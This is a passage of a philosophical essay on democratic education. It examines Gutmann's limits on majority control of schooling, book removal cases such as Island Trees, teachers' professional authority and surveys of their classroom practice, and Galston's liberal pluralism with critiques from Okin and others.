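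Gutmann derives the principle of deliberation from the word "reproduction". Citizens need practices for debating and making decisions about education, and children need enough experience of these to learn how they work. In the book, Gutmann had treated democratic control as the basic principle and nonrepression and nondiscrimination as its two limits. Listing deliberation as a principle beside them makes it clearer that voting alone is not enough. Hauptli (2023), in *A Quick Introduction to “Deliberative Democracy” and Democratic Education*, quotes a similar passage from the revised edition, where Gutmann says that citizens and their representatives owe one another justifications for the laws that bind them all. Her example of a lesson in deliberation comes from a Brooklyn high school, where pupils argued over whether the United States had been right to drop the atomic bomb on Hiroshima.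 The teacher kept asking the pupils how they knew what they claimed, and did not lecture.

Gutmann maintains that the two limits on majorities are part of democracy and not restraints brought in from another moral theory. Her argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A democracy is a society whose adult members share in ruling and continue to do so from one generation to the next.
2. By choosing how to educate children, today's majority affects whether the next generation will be able to share in ruling.
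3. Sharing in ruling takes more than a vote. It takes the ability to weigh rival views of how to live and what kind of society to have.
4. Schooling that stifles this ability, or that reaches only some children, deprives future citizens of their share.
5. A majority that adopts such schooling undermines the self-government from which its own authority comes, so it has no democratic right to do so.

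Similar reasoning explains why a legislature may not vote to cancel all later elections. A believer in majority rule might dismiss parental choice or personal autonomy as values he doesn't share, but he can't easily dismiss the conditions of majority rule itself. If the argument works, he can't reject these limits on majorities without giving up his own position.

### A school board removes a novel

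Suppose the elected school board of a small town votes five to two to remove a novel from the high school library. A father has complained that the narrator leaves his church and is happier for it. Three of the five who voted for removal agree with the father, and the other two think the book is badly written.

The board has legitimate authority to make many decisions that a good librarian would regret. Sherry reports that Gutmann lets majorities choose textbooks and decide whether schools must teach sex education. By the same reasoning, the board may set the library's budget. It may also have English classes read a dull novel instead of a great one, even though that would be a mistake.

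Removing a book from the library is different from choosing books for a class. A class has time for only a few books, so whoever chooses them has to leave out thousands, without necessarily objecting to them. A library book stays on the shelf for whoever wants it, so the board has to single it out to remove it, and its reason for doing so matters. If that reason is the father's, the board is using its power over education to stop pupils from considering a way of life. Nonrepression forbids this, even if the vote is unanimous.

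Gutmann would also look at how the board reached its decision. She suggests that the most effective way to avoid repression may be to change how democracies decide rather than to overrule them afterwards. The board could publish its reasons, hear from the librarian and the pupils, and require its members to read the whole novel before they vote. She expects such a process to educate the adults as well.

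A dispute on Long Island, New York, shows a limit of this suggestion. In 1976 the Island Trees school board removed several books from its libraries, among them Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse Five* and Richard Wright's *Black Boy*. A committee reviewed the books and decided to keep nearly all of them. According to *NY Schools are Banning Books. Here’s What You Can Do About it*, published by the NYCLU, the civil liberties group that took the board to court, the board removed them anyway and called them "anti-American, anti-Christian, anti-Semitic, and just plain filthy". The review was roughly the kind of process Gutmann recommends, but the board ignored it. Such a process can protect pupils only if the people in power have some reason to respect its results.

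The lawsuit, *Board of Education v. Pico*, reached the U.S. Supreme Court, where no single opinion won a majority. Under the resulting standard, as Schroeder (2021) describes it in *How to Ban a Book and Get Away With It*, a school board may not remove a book because it disagrees with the book's ideas but may remove one that lacks "educational suitability". The board put the books back in 1982. Education Week (1982) reported that lawyers on both sides still considered the case unresolved, and that a lawyer for the students complained that the board was still singling the books out for special treatment.

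Gutmann's rule has much the same gap as the legal one. In the invented town, three members voted to suppress an idea and two voted against bad prose. The motion needed both groups' votes to pass, and the principle of nonrepression does not settle whose reason counts. If the novel expressed contempt for a racial minority, the schools' duty to teach mutual respect would be a reason to remove it, but schools must also let pupils consider views that their teachers hate. The word "unnecessarily" in her definition leaves room for argument on either side. A board that had never bought the novel would have left pupils with the same library without a vote. Gutmann calls her theory a guide to moral reasoning and not a set of rigid rules, so she might accept all of this, but a librarian would still need to know whether to remove the book.

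### Whether the limits are democratic or liberal

The most doubtful step in Gutmann's argument is the claim that people must weigh rival ways of life to share in ruling. Someone can surely judge a tax or a war without ever having questioned her religion. Yet nonrepression protects deliberation about how to live as well as about how to govern. Critics can therefore say that Gutmann builds the liberal ideal of autonomy into her definition of democracy and then derives it from democracy. She comes close to admitting this in her 1993 essay, where she remarks that one might describe the choice she means as "autonomous" and grants in a footnote that a theory with these two limits is "a liberal democratic conception".

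The concession may weaken Gutmann's position less than it seems to. A rule can have liberal content and still rest on democratic grounds, just as a Catholic and an atheist may oppose torture for different reasons. Gutmann also allows schools to do things that a strictly neutral liberal would forbid, such as predisposing children to some ways of life. And citizens vote on divorce, abortion and schooling, where opinions about government are hard to separate from opinions about how to live. This last point is strongest where a way of life is a political issue. In other cases, Gutmann relies on her claim that civic and personal reflection need the same skills, a claim other liberals dispute.

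Gutmann writes that "we" are committed to collectively re-creating the society we share. Hauptli (2026), in *Gutmann On How Our Democratic Society Should Make Decisions About Education*, asks whether this is true of everyone, or even of a majority. Gutmann answers that her theory commands the allegiance of Americans so far as they share this commitment, or insist on living in a way that requires others to share it. That includes the Tennessee families in *Mozert*, who wanted their children to have the skills for modern life and to use the public schools. The theory has a much weaker claim on the Amish, who chiefly asked their neighbours to leave them alone.

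### Who decides what counts as repression

Even people who accept Gutmann's limits will disagree about when someone has crossed them. For example, a school board may say it removed a book because the book was bad, while the librarian says the board was suppressing an idea. If the board settles the dispute, the limit hardly restrains it, but if a judge does, citizens lose some of their control over the school.

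Gutmann lets judges overrule majorities in some cases. Sherry describes Gutmann's tentative argument for court-ordered busing, which sent children to schools in other neighbourhoods to end racial segregation. Segregated schools teach children racial stereotypes, so they violate nondiscrimination even when no law requires the segregation. Parents opposed busing so strongly that elected politicians could not safely support it, but many parents whose children had been bused came to see it as a good experience. Gutmann therefore relies on judges partly because elections had failed to correct the wrong and partly because public opinion could change once a court had acted.

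Gutmann's two limits can also conflict. In the 1980s most elementary school teachers were women and most administrators were men, from which children might learn that "men rule women and women rule children". To break the stereotype, Gutmann would count an applicant's sex as a qualification until there were enough men and women in both kinds of job. Sherry fairly objects that Gutmann never explains why this does not itself violate nondiscrimination. If a religious school discriminates by race, Gutmann permits legislatures to intervene but does not require them to, which in effect lets the majority decide between racial equality and the school's freedom.

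Her best reply is that no interpretation has to be final. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), written with the political theorist Dennis Thompson, she describes moral principles in politics as provisional, because people form and revise them as they argue. The board's opponents can appeal to a court or vote the board out at the next election, and the winners may later have to defend their own decision. Her rivals' theories also need interpreters, since a society that left schooling to parents would still have to decide when a parent had neglected a child.

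That seems right to me in theory, but revision takes time, and children grow up meanwhile. The books at Island Trees came back six years after the board removed them. By then, every pupil who had been in the high school in 1976 was old enough to have left. A theory that relies on later correction needs a way to protect children who are in school now.

### The child as more than a future citizen

A further objection is that Gutmann puts social reproduction ahead of the child's own interests, especially the child's interest in being able to run her own life later. Sex education is the hardest example for Gutmann, because she lets local communities decide against teaching it. A fifteen-year-old in a town that has done so may not know how to avoid a pregnancy that would change her life. She can still follow a debate about taxes, so her preparation for citizenship may be adequate. She has still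 been wronged, and it is hard to see how a theory built around democratic politics can explain why.

Gutmann has always thought education should serve children themselves as well as democracy. In a later essay, *Educating for Individual Freedom and Democratic Citizenship* (2021; first published in 2010), she condemns groups that treat children as "mere vehicles" for passing on power or culture, and says education should also give them the tools to choose their own lives. Her book recognises other purposes of schooling, such as teaching children to appreciate literature, science and sports. She could argue that a town violates nonrepression if it withholds sex education to keep its teenagers from considering other ways of living.

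This reply answers much of the complaint about autonomy, since nonrepression protects the child as well as the political order. It works less well for interests that have little to do with deliberation. As Sherry explains Gutmann's view, every child must receive enough education to take part in politics, and communities may decide how to distribute anything beyond that. Whether a child is taught music or given good advice about her health then depends largely on how her neighbours vote. The rule of nonexclusion also covers only "educable" children, and it defines what they need by what citizenship requires. A severely disabled boy who will never follow an election has as much interest in a good school as anyone else. The general rule against discrimination may help him, but the argument from conscious social reproduction gives little support to his claim.

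Brighouse also objects that Gutmann wrongly makes political participation part of a good life, which is a separate objection from his worry that civic education manufactures consent to the state. A nun or a devoted cellist may live well with almost no interest in politics, and a liberal state should not teach children that such a life is incomplete. Some of Gutmann's wording invites the charge. In her 1993 essay, she describes democratic citizens as "willing and able" to share in governing their society, and says that democratic education will not fully achieve its aims until Americans also share in self-determination at work.

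She can answer that self-government is valuable as a relation among citizens, which doesn't mean that each of them must take part to live well. The same essay leaves citizens free to shape their personal and political lives in many ways. If she means this, schools should make the cellist able to take part in politics and let the cellist decide whether to do so. But then the case for making children willing to take part has to rest on democracy's need for enough active citizens to keep it going. That is partly an empirical claim, and Gutmann cites studies in which conventional civics courses did little to increase pupils' political interest or knowledge. She concludes that schools should teach deliberation instead, though the lesson on Hiroshima shows only that a good teacher can get one class to argue well.

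## Teachers as a check on parents and majorities

Gutmann counts on teachers to resist overbearing majorities, but teachers are unelected public employees. Any right they have to resist the school board that employs them has to come from the job itself.

Professional authority is the right a job gives someone to make certain decisions, as long as they keep to the job's standards. Suppose a school board tells its high schools to cover immigration, and a civics teacher, Anna Reyes, uses her professional authority to have her class compare three rival bills and argue about them. This authority is separate from her expertise, which is what she knows about immigration law and about fifteen-year-olds. A retired judge in the town may know more law than she does, but that does not entitle him to plan her lesson. Reyes's private opinion is that the country should admit more immigrants. She may vote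 and march for that, but her job gives her no right to win her pupils over to her view.

### Democratic professionalism

Gutmann wants teachers to have a kind of independence she calls democratic professionalism. Under this principle, a school board may set the curriculum and choose the textbooks, but it may not dictate how teachers use them, as long as the teachers do not discriminate against pupils or repress reasonable points of view. Her reason, as Hauptli (2023) summarises it in *Supplement for Fourth Class*, is that teachers without enough intellectual authority of their own cannot teach pupils to be intellectually independent.

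Gutmann warns that professionals with too much independence fall into "the insolence of office" (a phrase from Hamlet), while those with too little suffer "the ossification of office". She thought American schoolteachers clearly suffered from ossification, with too many pupils, too much paperwork and too little time to prepare. She supported teachers' unions as an interim remedy, as long as they did not become strong enough to produce insolence.

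Bradshaw's *Democratic Teaching* quotes Gutmann's argument that when a board's control leaves teachers no discretion, few independent-minded people go into teaching, those who do are frustrated, and the teachers who conform teach their pupils to defer to authority. The claim about deference matters most for nonrepression, since pupils who watch a teacher avoid a question because she was ordered to may learn to avoid it too. But the claim may not hold for every order. A teacher who tells her class that she disagrees with a rule, but follows it because an elected board made it, may be teaching them something useful about democracy.

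### What could give teachers this authority

Knowledge is the most obvious ground. Reyes knows more about immigration law than most parents, and more about teaching teenagers than most board members. In *Citizenship Education and Speech in the College Classroom*, Brighouse (2022) points out that these are different kinds of knowledge. Teaching well requires understanding how students think and what mistakes they commonly make, but universities hire most of their teachers for their research.

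Both kinds of knowledge are good reasons for a board to leave methods to teachers, but they don't settle what schools should aim for. The British philosopher Michael Hand argues in *What students learn is more important than how* that evidence about which methods work best cannot show which knowledge is worth having. Research might find that debates make pupils more tolerant than lectures, but Reyes's training gives her no special standing to decide how much tolerance schools should aim for. Gutmann herself denies that expertise is necessary or sufficient for authority over education in a democracy.

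Teachers might instead appeal to a duty they owe to the child rather than to their employer. A prison doctor works for the prison, but she may refuse to sedate a healthy prisoner for the guards' convenience because her duty is to the patient. Such a duty explains better than knowledge does why a teacher might refuse an order rather than only advise against it. But parents and school boards also claim to act for the child. And if teachers had authority to pursue their pupils' good as they saw it, a devout teacher who sincerely believed that his pupils needed faith most could preach to them. The duty must therefore be narrower. Gutmann's principle limits it to protecting each pupil's ability to consider different ways of life.

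Even this duty is hard to carry out, because a teacher owes it to everyone in the room. Bradshaw, who taught in Boston's public schools, imagines a student lecturing the class that abortion and homosexuality are sinful, when one classmate has had an abortion and another is gay. If the teacher stays silent, those two may conclude that she has abandoned them, but if she silences the speaker, she may be repressing a view that other citizens hold.

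A third possible ground is fidelity to evidence. A board can decide whether pupils study evolution, but not whether evolution is true, and a teacher who calls the theory doubtful to please the board misleads her class. Unlike the other grounds, this one limits the teacher about as much as it empowers her, since Reyes cannot claim that the evidence has settled how many immigrants the country should admit. Gutmann also wants schools to teach evolution and not creationism, but for civic reasons. According to Hauptli, she thinks secular standards of reasoning give people of different faiths a fairer and firmer basis for settling their differences peacefully, though she does not claim that these standards are neutral among religions.

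### When to teach a claim as settled

Evidence is a better guide to fossils than to morals. In *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008), Hand defended one test for both, which he calls the epistemic criterion. It depends on a distinction between directive teaching, which aims to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, and non-directive teaching, which aims only at understanding. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, gives a rough version of the test:

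1. If we know that a claim is true, teachers should teach it as true.
2. If we know that it is false, they should try to rid pupils of the belief.
3. If we know neither, but the claim has enough in its favour to be a live option, they should teach it as possibly true and leave pupils to make up their own minds.

Hand's test for whether to teach a question as open is the strength of the arguments, however many people accept them. In 2007 he argued that schools should not treat the morality of homosexuality as an open question, because the arguments against homosexuality fail. Immigration is different, since informed people weigh its benefits and drawbacks differently and no argument has settled the matter. By Hand's test, Reyes should teach it as open even if the whole town agrees with her. Hand thinks education should help people believe what they have good reason to believe, and a teacher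 who presents a settled question as open gives them a false idea of which view the reasons support.

The simpler behavioural criterion treats a question as open if people disagree about it. A handful of Holocaust deniers could then make the Holocaust a matter of classroom debate. In *Of Conspiracy and Controversy*, Bezalel rejects the behavioural criterion for lessons on conspiracy theories and finds the epistemic one necessary, though not sufficient.

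On the political criterion, teachers present a moral claim as settled when it follows from values the political community shares, for example that slavery is wrong or that women should have the vote. This will appeal to people who worry about legitimacy, because the state takes no side beyond those shared values. But communities can share bad values. In 1950, the voters of many Southern towns would have agreed that segregation was right. A defender can reply that the relevant values are those of liberal democracy, not the local electorate, but then somebody has to say what liberal democracy implies. Public-reason liberalism is a related view on which the state may act only on reasons that all reasonable citizens can accept. In *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, Tillson (2023) argues that this view either has absurd consequences for the curriculum or undermines itself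 in trying to avoid them.

The American education scholars Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy ask instead whether a political question is authentic, meaning that it is being debated in legislatures, courts and election campaigns. A busy teacher can check this in a newspaper, but can't apply Hand's test that way. The drawback is that a well-funded campaign can reopen a question without offering any new arguments.

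Other critics doubt that teachers must choose between persuading and staying neutral. Warnick and Smith's *The Controversy Over Controversies* (2014) proposes "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher may favour a view while keeping the discussion open. Maughn Gregory argues that teachers should focus on how people form and check beliefs rather than on the conclusions.

Tillson argues that Hand's distinction has a practical weakness because it depends on what the teacher intends. Two teachers could run identical lessons, and only the one who meant to persuade would be teaching directively. Tillson considers judging by conduct instead, such as which answers a teacher marks wrong. If Reyes tells her class "I believe we should admit more people", she is reporting a belief, which Hand says he never objected to. If she marks down an essay for arguing the opposite, she is treating the question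 as settled. Tillson also thinks Hand's two main arguments fail, and he keeps the test only for what he calls momentous propositions, where a false belief would do serious harm. The safety of a vaccine would presumably qualify, but the date of a minor battle would not.

Even if Hand's test is a good way to decide what to teach as settled, it leaves open who should decide, since a school board could apply it too. The test supports teachers' authority only if they judge the evidence better than boards do or face less pressure to ignore it. That is plausible for evolution but much less plausible for disputed moral questions. A teaching certificate is not much help with those, and a teacher who announces that her own moral conclusion is "known" is close to the arrogance that can come with holding office.

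### Unelected, like-minded and employed by the board

Voters can remove a school board but not Reyes. Her defenders can point out that she decides much less than the board does, and that democracies give judges and auditors similar independence because officials can't act as a check on people who can dismiss them at will. But judges publish their reasons and higher courts can overrule them, while most of what Reyes does happens out of public view. It would help if the district published a list of the questions its schools treat as settled, so that parents could compare a lesson with the list and complain. But a board might write its own prejudices into the list, and a committee of teachers would be setting the rules for its own members. Details like this matter, and Sherry complains that Gutmann gives few of them on how to carry out her general suggestions.

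Teachers may also share a narrow outlook. Brighouse cites a study that found 33.5 registered Democrats for every registered Republican among American history professors. Schoolteachers are a different and much larger group, so the figure does not describe them, but a similar concern applies. He doubts that many professors try to recruit students to their politics. Much more often, he thinks, they have never thought carefully about separating their own views from their work, and their colleagues agree with them. He recommends training and a shared professional ethic. Several hundred teachers on his campus have taken a course called The Discussion Project, which teaches them how to get all their students to speak frankly. He would welcome more conservative colleagues, but thinks that without training they would be just as unprepared. He is probably right about that, though training cannot give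 teachers colleagues who disagree with them.

The hardest objection is that teachers work for the state they are supposed to check. Gutmann's answer relies on tenure and impartial review, so that a board cannot fire Reyes just because it dislikes her lesson on immigration, but her years in the job are not enough to protect her. Parents who think she is pushing her politics would also need a hearing. The reviewers have to be independent of the board, and their decisions have to bind it, unlike those of the review committee at Island Trees.

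### What teachers do with their discretion

Hess and McAvoy's *The Political Classroom* (2015) examines what happens when teachers use their independence to hold political discussions. Between 2005 and 2009, the study followed 35 teachers and 1,001 students in 21 high schools in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Some teachers mostly lectured, while others ran regular discussions that students had to prepare for. Students in the discussion classes tended to be more engaged and to become more interested in politics. Hess and McAvoy argue that teachers should use their professional judgment to decide whether to disclose their own views, taking into account the students, the evidence and the aims of the lesson. The teachers were not a random sample, so the study shows what is possible in a classroom but not how often it happens.

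National surveys by the research organisation RAND suggest that many teachers would rather avoid political and social issues. RAND (2023) reports that by early 2022, school or district leaders had told a quarter of public school teachers to limit discussion of these issues. Chalkbeat's *Chilling effect* puts the figure at nearly one in three in states with official restrictions and just over one in five elsewhere.

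*Teachers are limiting lessons on politics and social issues, report finds* (2024) reports that 65 percent of the 1,400 teachers in RAND's nationally representative 2023 survey had decided for themselves to limit discussion of political and social issues, nearly double the share who reported being under a state restriction. Local restrictions seem to influence teachers more than state ones. RAND's *Seven Takeaways on How Teachers Are Reacting to Restrictions on Discussing Race* (2024) puts the share who limited discussion at over 80 percent among teachers under only a local restriction and 63 percent among those under only a state one. This is a problem for Gutmann's argument, because the local board is the majority a teacher is best placed to resist and also the one that can most easily make her life difficult.

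In a later survey, reported in *Instruction About Social and Political Topics in K–12 Public Schools*, Woo, Diliberti and colleagues asked 1,479 teachers in January and February 2024 which of ten topics they had taught or expected to teach that school year. Eighty percent chose stories or histories about people of color, 30 percent chose gun control or gun rights, and 16 percent chose abortion. The low figures are partly due to the mix of teachers surveyed, since a first-grade or algebra teacher seldom has reason to bring up abortion. Half of the 83 secondary social studies teachers had taught it or expected to.

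In the 20 states with restrictions, 30 percent of teachers addressed gender identity, compared with 53 percent in other states. For stories or histories about gay and transgender people, the figures were 23 and 47 percent. Both gaps remained after Woo and colleagues controlled for differences among teachers, schools and communities, even though only six of the 20 states explicitly banned teaching about these subjects. Teachers were equally likely to cover stories or histories about people of color in both groups of states. These are teachers' own reports, and they don't show whether the lessons were fair or whether the laws caused the differences.

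K-12 Dive reported that in the 2023 survey, 55 percent of teachers in places with no restriction still limited political discussion. They cited a lack of guidance from their leaders. Teachers across the survey also feared upsetting parents and doubted that their leaders would back them if parents complained. A teacher who leaves out abortion because her pupils are seven is using professional judgment, but one who leaves it out because she expects no support from her principal is close to what Gutmann calls ossification, even though nobody has ordered her to avoid the topic. She might even welcome a published list of what she may teach, since it would give her permission.

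## Galston: a state that protects diversity

Gutmann holds that part of a teacher's job is to ask pupils to question the way of life they grew up in. William Galston, an American political theorist who worked on domestic policy in the Clinton White House, thinks the state should not give teachers this task. He has long campaigned for civic education and wants the state to have a role in the classroom, but he objects to teaching children that people live well only if they have examined and chosen their way of life. He made the case in an article, "Two Concepts of Liberalism" (1995), and a short book, *Liberal Pluralism* (2002).

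### Autonomy and diversity

Galston thinks liberals have inherited two projects and wrongly treat them as one. The liberalism of autonomy comes from the Enlightenment and draws on Kant and Mill. It aims to free people from unexamined custom so that they can direct their own lives by reason. The liberalism of diversity comes from the settlement after the Reformation, when Catholics and Protestants who had fought for generations slowly accepted that they would have to share a country. Each side had to give up using the state against the other, but could remain just as certain of its faith.

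The two projects agree about much, including free speech and fair trials. They conflict over people like Ruth's parents, supposing their faith tells them to trust scripture over their own judgment. A school that teaches Ruth to accept only beliefs that survive her own scrutiny sides with reason over faith, and so against her parents. Galston wants the state to stay out of the argument between reason and faith. "Properly understood, liberalism is about the protection of legitimate diversity," he writes, in a line the legal philosopher Leslie Green quotes in a review of *Liberal Pluralism*.

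Galston also had a political reason. At a 2002 panel, transcribed in Pew Research Center's *Value Pluralism and the Challenges of Freedom*, he recalled working on Walter Mondale's presidential campaign and watching enraged Christians enter politics to oppose what they saw as secularist excess. Stephen Macedo, a Princeton political theorist on the same panel, replied that if the danger is a religious backlash, Galston should say so and leave the philosophy out. But fear of a backlash justifies placating only groups large enough to cause one, and Galston also wants to protect small groups.

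### From many good lives to a limited state

Galston's argument starts from value pluralism, which he takes from the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Value pluralists hold that some ways of life really are bad, but that the good ones are good in different ways, and no ranking of them is right for everyone. Baltzly (2014), in *Four Strikes for Pluralist Liberalism (And Two Cheers for Classical Liberalism)*, points out that a man who campaigned for office by day and retreated to a monastery at weekends might get the benefits of neither life. Value pluralists also hold that no common scale shows whether the politician or the monk lives better.

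Galston also claims expressive liberty for everyone, not only for parents. In the chapter *Three Sources of Liberal Pluralism*, Galston (2002) gives the example of the Jews of Spain and Portugal, whom the Inquisition forced to renounce their practices or endure persecution. He adds that people do not usually choose to be Jewish, yet being able to live as Jews matters greatly to them. Expressive liberty therefore differs from autonomy. It requires that a person's way of life match her beliefs, however she came to hold them.

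Galston also argues that the state is only one of several sources of authority. As a young man he admired Aristotle, who placed the political community above every other association, but he came to think that parents, churches and clubs have authority that the state did not give them. In *The Practice of Liberal Pluralism* (2004), he compares the laws that regulate churches with environmental laws, which regulate air and water but do not create them. Such groups need not adopt the state's principles. The Catholic Church may refuse to ordain women, though a bank that refused to promote them would break the law.

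The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many ways of life are good, and no ranking of them is valid for everyone.
2. The state therefore cannot justify steering everyone towards one of them by claiming that it is best. This applies to a life of critical reflection as much as to a life of prayer.
3. People have a weighty interest in living, and raising their children, by their deepest beliefs, whether or not they have examined them.
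4. Parents and communities have authority of their own, which does not come from the state.
5. The state must therefore justify any interference with how they live, and where it cannot, it should leave them alone.

Galston calls the resulting policy maximum feasible accommodation. The state accommodates as many ways of life as it can without endangering the security of individuals or the unity of the political order. It can justify interfering to set the common rules that different groups need to share a country, to prevent great evils such as cruelty or mass starvation, or to ensure its own survival. Galston often says that a sect practising human sacrifice would get no exemption. As Green remarks, no liberal theory would tolerate ritual murder, so the example is a weak test of Galston's theory, and schools are a better one.

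### What the state may require of every child

In *Expressive Liberty, Moral Pluralism, Political Pluralism*, Galston (1999) draws on *Yoder* and two earlier U.S. Supreme Court rulings. In *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), the Court struck down a law against teaching in foreign languages. Nebraska had used the law to convict a teacher for using German in a Bible class at a Lutheran school. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), the Court struck down an Oregon law that required nearly all children to attend public schools. Galston concludes that parents and the state share authority over education, and that the state may not take certain measures even if they would produce better citizens.

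Galston thinks the state may require parents to have their children educated and may set a minimum that all schools, including private ones, must teach. In the 1995 article, this minimum covers the normal development of a child's basic capacities and what he calls social rationality, the understanding people need to take part in their society, economy and political system. The state may also teach civic virtues, as long as it keeps to what he calls "the public essentials". The most important of these is tolerance, by which he means refusing to use the state's power to impose one's views on others. A tolerant citizen may still think her neighbours' religion is false and tell them so.

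The state may not abolish private schools or make pupils profess what they do not believe, as West Virginia did when it required the children of Jehovah's Witnesses to salute the flag. It may regulate religious schools, but not so heavily that they lose what makes them distinctive, and it may not set out to make children sceptical of the way of life they inherited. An inspector could require Ruth's school to teach her to read, how a law is passed, and that people of other faiths have the same rights as she does, but could not require her teachers to encourage her to doubt her own faith. Galston thinks the county in *Mozert* could and should have accommodated the parents' original request.

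Galston suggests that the more a state expects of its citizens, the more it has to interfere in their lives to get it. He retells Rousseau's story of a Spartan mother who was told that her five sons had died in battle. She replied that this was not what she had asked, and she thanked the gods when she learned that Sparta had won. To produce such citizens, Sparta had to weaken their attachment to their families. Gutmann's citizens, who are willing as well as able to share in governing, are much less alarming, but they too need more from their schools than Galston's do. Galston's own essentials may be less minimal than they sound, since he has also defended teaching a heroic version of national history.

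Galston thinks illiberal communities do less harm to democracy than people fear. In the nineteenth century, American Protestants worried that Catholic immigrants would undermine democracy, and they were wrong. He also cites research by Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady, who found that Protestant fundamentalist churches give political skills to people who have little money or education. This is good evidence about churches whose members live and work among other Americans, but weak evidence about communities that keep their children away from everyone else.

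### A real right to leave

Galston lets communities live by principles that most liberals dislike, but only if their members can leave. This right would be worth little if it meant only that nobody locks the gate. Suppose that Ruth, now nineteen, stops believing. Galston sets four conditions for her to have a real chance of leaving:

- Knowledge: she must be aware that there are other ways to live.
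- Capacity: she must be able to assess them if she comes to want to.
- Psychological freedom: nobody may have brainwashed her, or put her under pressure that works like force without being physical.
- Fitness: she must be able to take part effectively in at least one way of life outside her community.

In the dialogue *À propos de The Practice of Liberal Pluralism de William Galston* (Galston, Bolagnos and colleagues, 2006), Galston later added that the right to leave a community is meaningless in practice if the community owns everything in common and keeps it all when a member departs. He thinks the state has a duty to prevent such arrangements, and to prevent isolation so complete that it amounts to brainwashing.

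These conditions seem to require the education for autonomy that Galston wanted to avoid. In the same dialogue, the political theorist Roberto Merrill asked him whether people must be autonomous to actually be able to leave, and whether the state must therefore educate them for autonomy. Galston answered that theorists who talk about autonomy mean a highly developed ability to reflect rationally and to criticize oneself and one's community. Leaving a group takes much less than that, and people regularly leave churches without any talent for philosophy.

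This is a good answer to liberals who want schools to make every child a follower of Mill, but a much weaker one to those who only want schools to teach pupils how to examine a way of life and let them decide whether to do so. Galston's capacity condition already requires the ability to assess other ways of life. Ruth will need that ability at nineteen, so she has to acquire it earlier, when she has no wish to leave and her parents may not want her to learn it. The knowledge condition raises the same difficulty. If Ruth has been taught only that atheists exist and are going to hell, she can hardly consider becoming one. If the state must ensure she knows more, the inspector may have to ask what her school teaches about atheism after all.

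Galston could reply that his conditions specify what a person must have, not where she must get it. Ruth may learn about atheists from an uncle or a Saturday job. Most American children can hardly avoid learning how other people live, so the state could leave their schools alone and step in only where a community has cut its children off. That still differs from requiring the lesson in every school. But Galston too must sometimes require schooling that helps children assess their way of life, so the disagreement is then about how much reflection is enough and when the state must act. *The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* (2006) proposes an education for autonomy that aims only at a reasonable ability to leave one's community. Galston would reject the name, but his own conditions require much the same thing.

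In *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, Ben-Porath (2010) thinks exit rights fail because minimal ones are little more than nominal, while robust ones intrude so far that communities lose much of their independence. She describes the "lost boys" of the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous American sect. Some left by choice, and the leader sent others away because polygamy required fewer young men than young women. Many then struggled with unemployment and drugs or alcohol, which may well have discouraged others from leaving.

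Ben-Porath would have the state help adults who leave their communities to enter work and civic life, much as it helps immigrants, and interfere less with how those communities school their children. This would do much to meet the fitness condition without school inspections, but it would not help a woman who has never been able to imagine leaving.

### Okin and the daughters

Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political theorist, agreed that the right to leave must override any right of the group. But in "Mistresses of Their Own Destiny" (2002), she argued that girls in many traditional communities are much less able than boys to use it. Their parents may give them less schooling and marry them off young, and they may grow up learning to defer to men and distrust their own judgment. The same right to leave then gives girls much less freedom than it gives boys.

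Galston's own conditions are enough to make this a serious problem for him. A girl whose schooling ends with an early marriage may lack the capacity to judge other ways of life and the fitness to live one. If she has learned that a woman's opinion does not count, she may also lack psychological freedom, although people would not ordinarily call her upbringing brainwashing.

Okin also asked why a woman should have to leave at all. A mother may love her family and believe in God but still want her daughters to have the same schooling as her sons. The right to leave offers her equality only if she gives up nearly everything else she values.

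Galston accuses Okin of "civic totalism" and says the impulse to remake every part of life according to a single idea of justice is tyrannical. This is a reasonable worry about a state that would redistribute the housework or make churches ordain women, but it does not answer her argument about leaving, which relies on Galston's own standard. A state that forbids child marriage and requires equal schooling for girls is securing the conditions he set, so he should support it. He has less to offer the mother who wants to stay. Outsiders may criticise her community, and he accepts that government may withhold a tax exemption from an institution with obnoxious views on race, as it did from Bob Jones University. He could extend this to obnoxious views about women, but such pressure may take decades to work, if it works at all.

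Green also complains that Galston defends people's freedom to lead their own lives and then extends it to control over other people's lives. Deciding to leave school, for example, is different from deciding to take someone else out. Galston argues that parents on average understand their children better than officials do. Green doubts that any pluralist can believe this of religious parents with a sceptical child, or straight parents with a gay one, because if people flourish in different ways, the life that suits a parent may not suit the child.

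### Whether pluralism supports toleration

Some philosophers, including Arneson in *Value Pluralism Does Not Support Liberalism*, deny that value pluralism gives the state any reason to leave people alone. Suppose farming and music are both good lives and nobody can rank them. A government that made everyone farm would need to claim only that farming is a good life and the country needs food, not that farming is better. The musicians could complain that they want to choose for themselves, but for a pluralist, choice is one good among many. Baltzly concludes that a consistent pluralist should accept some illiberal societies as legitimate.

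Pluralism is also about the variety of good lives, but people usually need toleration from those who think their way of life is bad. For example, a Protestant can learn that farming and music are equally worthwhile without learning whether to tolerate Catholics.

Macedo agrees that many public disputes set one good against another, but on the 2002 panel he said this was a reason to weigh the goods case by case. He objected that Galston's presumption in favour of diversity puts "a heavy finger" on the scale. Nicholas Wolterstorff, a philosopher of religion who shares much of Galston's politics, asked why pluralism should allow limits on expressive liberty for the sake of civic unity but not for the sake of autonomy. Governments already stop landowners from draining wetlands, even though draining them threatens neither civic unity nor anyone's safety.

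Galston argues that the state cannot reasonably impose a single ranking of good lives, because nobody can give a reason for one that binds everyone. This works only if the state owes each citizen such a reason before it coerces him. Most liberals accept that principle, but they do not derive it from value pluralism. Boutland (2017) tries to rescue the argument by separating the personal values that shape individual lives from political values. A pluralist could then treat liberty as a political value without ranking it above personal goods, but liberty would still need a separate defence.

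Pluralism can still defeat the argument that schools must make children autonomous because only an autonomous life is good. But the positive case for leaving people alone has to come from expressive liberty, the third step in the argument above. Galston then has to explain why parents' expressive liberty should count for so much while the child is still forming the beliefs she will want to live by.

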